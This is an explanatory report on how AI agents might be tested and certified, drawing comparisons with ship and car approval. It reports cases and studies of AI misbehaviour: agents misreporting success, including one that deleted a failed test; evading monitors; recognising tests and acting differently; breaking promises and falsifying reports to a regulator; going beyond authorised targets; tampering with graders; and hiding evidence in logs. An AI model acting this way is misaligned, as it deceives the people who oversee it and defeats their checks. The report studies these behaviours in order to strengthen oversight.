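People are harder to simulate. Developers often use a second language model to play the customer or colleague, the equivalent of a target ship. This simulated user may be unrealistically patient and consistent. Testers can compare it with records of real conversations to see how often people change their minds, leave out a fact or give up. However, rare behaviour is as hard to check as it is for ships' crews. The records also show reactions to an earlier agent, which may not predict how people will react to its successor.

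*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions of real coding agent use. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests.

These figures neither confirm nor contradict Gray Swan's, because the models, tasks and definitions differ. A proper check would be to rebuild a random sample of real sessions in the simulator and run the same model with the same grader. If the model misrepresented success in 2% of real sessions, 1,000 rebuilt ones should produce about 20 cases, and chance alone would rarely move the count outside 10 to 30. A count of 60 would show that the simulator provoked the behaviour more often than real work does. Coding sessions suit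 this check because their files and commands survive, whereas telephone negotiations would be much harder to rebuild.

### An agent with a narrow job

The strongest objection to this comparison is that nobody has to give an agent general tools. Suppose an online shop uses an agent only for refunds. The agent can read the customer's order, refund up to €50 and write to the customer. It cannot browse the web, run code or open other orders. The payment software, which contains no language model, enforces the limits and stops all refunds once they reach €2,000 in a day.

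| Event | State | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A customer asks for €30 because a parcel never arrived | Normal operation | The agent checks the tracking record and pays |
| The tracking service fails | Degraded: the agent can no longer confirm deliveries, but its rules allow small refunds without confirmation | It pays claims of up to €15 and holds the rest |
| A customer claims €400 for a broken television | Fallback: the claim is outside the envelope | The agent freezes the case and passes it to an employee |
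| Refunds reach €2,000 by noon | Beyond the fallback state | The payment software blocks further refunds and alerts a manager |

An operational envelope makes sense here, and the fallback state, freezing the claim, is safer than most at sea because a stopped ship can drift onto rocks. A frozen claim may still leave a customer waiting, and somebody must have time to deal with it. The shop also has to prevent half-finished actions, such as cancelling an order without returning the money. The daily cap limits direct losses to €2,000 a day whatever goes wrong inside the model, provided the payment software is secure.

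The remaining gap is the text customers write. If someone asks for €20 because a charger caught fire, the amount is within the envelope, so the payment software detects nothing unusual. Only the agent can recognise that the shop may need to warn other buyers. The ferry's monitor has the same limitation when only the cameras can detect a wooden boat.

| Premise | Automated cars | Agent with general tools | Refund agent |
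|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, detectable limits | Transfers | Lacks a basis where only instructions set the limits | Transfers for limits that other software enforces |
| Situations as parameters | Transfers, with an incomplete list | Lacks a basis beyond small sets of categories | Transfers for amounts, dates and delivery status, but not for free text |
| Agreed rules of conduct | Transfers, country by country | Restricted to unambiguous violations | Transfers as far as the shop's refund policy is precise |
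| A simulator checked against measurements | Transfers, less well for other road users | Restricted to copied tools and work that testers can rebuild | Transfers for past claims, which the shop can replay and compare with its employees' decisions |

Replaying past claims can even support an upper limit on the failure rate, if future claims resemble past ones and the agent behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test.

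### What the restrictions cost

Suppose the shop receives 100 claims a day, which take employees an average of eight minutes each. The agent can settle 70 of them, which average €20 each and total €1,400, below the daily cap. The other 30 are harder and take 12 minutes each, so employees still spend 360 of the original 800 minutes, and the agent saves only 55% of the work despite handling 70% of the claims.

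Some restrictions don't reduce a model's performance. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models multi-step tasks with shortcuts available, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that evaluate the work. Hardening the environment against these shortcuts cut cheating by 87.7% without reducing success at the tasks, because the tasks could be done honestly without them. That result may not carry over to harder work, since models that almost never cheated on the ordinary tasks did so more often on harder variants.

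Other restrictions remove a tool the system needs for the task, as when Astra gave up the chess program and lost. A developer measuring how much a restriction reduces performance should count only successes achieved without cheating, both before and after the restriction. If cheated passes count as successes, as they would have in Kouremetis's 41.5%, closing a loophole looks like a loss of ability.

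The largest drawback, which is harder to measure, is that the refund agent cannot find patterns across orders because it reads one at a time. A general agent might find that 40 complaints about late parcels all involve the same warehouse, and contact the warehouse to find out what went wrong. The shop could close the last gap in its tests by replacing the free text with a menu of complaints, but then an ordinary program could handle refunds, with little need for a language model.

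## Whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in service

Every certificate assumes that the approved system will behave in service as it did under test. For example, replaying old claims is a valid test of a refund agent only if the agent handles them as it would live claims. The assumption can fail if the developer tuned the system to tests known in advance, if the system recognises a test and behaves differently, if the system changes after approval, or if the assessor saw only the favourable evidence.

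### Tuning to known tests

DNV publishes a standard format for collision avoidance tests, along with baseline cases that developers, researchers and regulators can use for free. The traffic generator that Pedersen and colleagues describe is public too. Since DNV also certifies these systems, developers can practise on the cases an assessor is likely to start with. This is mostly good, because developers fix faults before their ships meet other vessels. It becomes a problem when a fix works only for the published case, for instance when a programmer adjusts a threshold until the ship passes one situation and never tries similar ones.

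If tuned software passes all 55 standard situations but still fails in 2% of encounters of the same types, a set of 150 encounters the developer has never seen has a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure. The certifier can keep such a set secret or, better, generate it after the developer has handed over the final version. The developer may know the generator and its ranges without knowing which encounters it will produce. Tuning to the whole range does little harm, because the certifier wants software that handles everything the generator can produce.

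Once a developer learns which encounter its software failed, that encounter is no longer hidden, and the certifier should publish it and draw a replacement. Replacements are easy to produce because programs can generate them. *Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing* (Bolbot, Gkerekos and colleagues, 2022) covers this kind of generation.

A conventional planner calculates a manoeuvre from positions and speeds, so it will choose the same manoeuvre in a simulator as at sea if those inputs are the same. It could recognise a test only if somebody had programmed it to, as Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and control their emissions fully only then. A planner trained in a simulator may come to depend on that simulator's quirks, but this is an accident of training, not an attempt to pass the test, and new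 cases in a different simulator would probably reveal it.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models can work out from the details of a task that they are probably being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. OpenAI treats it as one form of "metagaming", in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario.

The easiest way to measure a model's awareness of being tested is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests models before release, found awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been less aware of the tests, or may have written about that awareness less. OpenAI warns that metagaming may not stay visible in the written reasoning.

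*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements that don't depend on what a model writes. A monitor of the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers pushed Claude Fable 5's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was influencing what the model did. The paper also cites preliminary evidence from Schoen and colleagues (2025) that alignment training carried over significantly worse to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

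*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. It reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two models performed similarly on most alignment evaluations, although the newer one more often left known obstacles out of its reports. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground. He may be right, but the scores could also be similar because the greater awareness made no difference to these tests.

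In an invented example, an agent cuts corners in 1% of the tasks it takes for tests and 20% of those it takes for real work, and it guesses correctly which kind of task it has nine times out of ten. Testers would measure a rate of 2.9%, while users would experience 18.1%. More test runs would make the 2.9% estimate more precise but no closer to 18.1%. A 3/n limit calculated from such runs has the same problem.

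### What a model does for its grader

Training by reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader, the automated process that scores a model's output, rates highly. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the latter reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically. The experiment, published in July 2026, therefore put the two in conflict:

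1. A language model wrote thousands of memos, articles and papers describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. The researchers trained one copy of the model under study on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

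They didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test. They included a rival authority because a model that learns only that the grader likes double quotation marks may conclude that users like them too.

Let R₁ be how often a model does a certain thing when it believes the grader wants it and the rival does not, and R₂ how often it does the same thing when the preferences are swapped. The gap is

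ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂))

and a positive value means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In most tests the method identified the right authority. The exception was the version meant to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tests. They blame weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader, but small gaps still deserve caution.

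They then studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour on harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tests, grew as training went on. The gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets, and the results were mixed on the other two.

The result most relevant to certification comes from a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

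| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The change of belief roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's by about 68. Before reading any of the documents, the late version broke the promise nearly 87% of the time. If the late version believed an assessor's test was checking its honesty, the assessor might record a rate of broken promises near 9% while users experienced a rate near 87%. A further test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

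These versions of o3 never reached the public, and the implanted beliefs were fictional, so the percentages don't apply to the o3 that people used. The documents also lowered the early version's rate under both beliefs, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The size of the effect also varies between models. Training to cheat on tests raised the average gap on one coding choice from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in another open model, Kimi K2.5.

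### Tests built from real work

If models behave differently in tests, one remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real work. In the invented example, if the agent could only guess at random whether a task was a test, it would cut corners in 10.5% of tasks both in tests and in service. The measured rate would then be correct, though much higher than 2.9%.

The attack on Hugging Face by agents in July led to some evidence that real events improve tests. OpenAI used the incident to design an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases. The public had been using that model since July, so the test exposed a common fault in a product already in service.

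GPT-6 Astra did so in none, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI knew about the incident before it released the model. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI updated it to clarify how the evaluation related to the model's training and to the incident. OpenAI also added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A certifier would want the same test with new targets and new temptations, written after training had ended.

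Developers can also build simulations from recorded work. OpenAI tried to forecast GPT-6 Astra's misaligned behaviour by simulating the model's deployment on internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Real requests contain unfinished thoughts and odd file names that invented ones tend to lack. The forecast becomes good evidence for certification if the developer publishes it before release and then counts the same behaviour in service. Zhang's study of 8,600 coding sessions suggests that such counting is feasible.

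### What an outside reviewer may see

Even a realistic test is of little use to an assessor who never sees the result. METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff, who held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They were studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not how a model behaves in service, but a reviewer of either needs the same kind of access.

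METR's reviewers could freely share their main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the missing material, Anthropic refused. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, accepted in a letter on 4 December that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

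The access still revealed information that the public could not have known. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

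Redactions on this scale are avoidable. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR found the redactions in an earlier document justified on balance. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to internal models, and METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

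METR has a clear advantage over classification societies, which are paid by shipowners and manufacturers. It accepts no payment for such assessments, only access and free use of models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It also disagrees in public. In May METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and none of the ship approvals described earlier came with such criticism. METR's serious weakness is that it has no certificate to withhold, whereas a society can withhold one until it has seen what it asked for.

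Trade secrets are a much weaker reason to keep evidence from a regulator than from competitors, where the reason is a good one. A flag administration can inspect, in confidence, designs that a shipyard would never publish. A government body with the same duty of confidentiality could read the unredacted evidence, and METR could then publish its judgement alongside a statement from officials who had checked it.

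### Limited release before full release

AI developers already restrict some early releases, much as a provisional certificate limits a ship to a certain area and period. OpenAI explained in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (26 June 2026) that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. General release followed on 9 July. GPT-6 Astra also went to a limited set of organisations first.

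Both releases limited who bore the early risk. However, OpenAI announced on the day of Astra's limited release that paying customers would have it within days. A ship gets a full certificate after its provisional period only if it passes its remaining tests, so an administration that copied OpenAI's approach would be promising the full certificate before the sea trials.

A short trial can yield far more evidence for an AI model than for a ship, because thousands of copies of the model work at once. The ferry with 20 encounters a day would have 260 in the 13 days between the preview and the release of GPT-5.6. If nothing went wrong, the 3/n limit on its failure rate would be about 1 in 87. If trusted partners ran 100,000 tasks a day on a model over the same period without a failure, the limit would be about 1 in 430,000. But if people checked only 2,000 of those tasks, chosen at random, and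 found no failures, the limit would be about 1 in 670. Trusted partners may also use a model more carefully than the public will, so a certifier should widen access in several steps and check a new sample at each.

### Approval when the model keeps changing

Surveyors re-examine a ship after a major modification. AI developers object that their products change too often for this, and OpenAI's release dates support them. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, updated two smaller models on 7 October, added GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and published the card for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. An eleven-week review, as long as METR's, that began on the day GPT-6 Astra came out would have ended on 19 November, two days after its successor appeared. Delay can also be unsafe. If every new model had needed a review of that length, people would have used GPT-5.6 Sol, with its 48% failure rate, for longer.

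Much of the retesting can run automatically, though, and some already does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for the October update, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for GPT-6.1 Terra, list many of the same evaluations as the September card, among them resistance to jailbreaks and respect for warnings. A regulator could build on these regression tests by deciding in advance which results would block a release, and by scaling the rest of the evidence to the size of the change. A possible set of rules:

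| Change | Evidence before release |
|---|---|
| Interface text that never reaches the model | A record of the change |
| New standing instructions, or a new tool | Automated regression tests, with new cases for the tool |
| Further training | The same tests with newly written cases, a measurement of reward-seeking and a limited release |
| A new base model, or new authority over money or machinery | Full approval |

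Anthropic took a step in this direction in 2025, when it argued that its assessment of sabotage risk also applied to future models within a stated scope. The lines are hard to draw because a developer in a hurry has a reason to call a large change small. Further training belongs near the bottom of the table because of the o3 experiment. In that experiment, the effect of the grader's supposed wishes on promise-breaking grew from 16 percentage points in the early version to 78 in the late version, although both versions came from the same training run.

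Small changes can also add up. Suppose a model fails in 1% of tasks and each monthly update makes failures 10% more common. Testers would need about 160,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting one such rise at the usual 5% significance level. After a year the failure rate would be about 3.1%, and about 700 runs of each version would be enough to detect the total increase. Regression tests should therefore compare every update with both the previous month's version and the version that received full approval.

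### Reports from service

Once a system is in use, comparing its failure rate in service with its rate in the tests directly checks whether the tests predicted its behaviour. SOLAS obliges flag states to investigate the most serious accidents, and the MASS Code adds annual surveys that include operational records. For AI, METR was still proposing in July 2026 how independent researchers could investigate incidents, what access they would need and how they should share their findings. In September, its president gave written testimony to the US Senate about the Hugging Face attack and wider patterns in the risks from agents.

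A count of incidents alone does not give a failure rate, so a useful report would list, for each version of the model, the number of tasks, the number that people checked at random and the number of failures they found. Suppose a model failed in 1% of its approval tests, and reviewers then found 40 failures in 1,000 randomly chosen tasks from service. A gap that large would almost never occur by chance. The regulator could return the model to limited release until the developer found the cause, much as a flag administration can restrict a ship whose sea trials contradict its simulations.

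Comparing an agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in service requires reliable records. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended that developers protect the tools that record what agents do as critical security infrastructure. An agent with permission to edit its own logs could make its service record look as clean as its test results.
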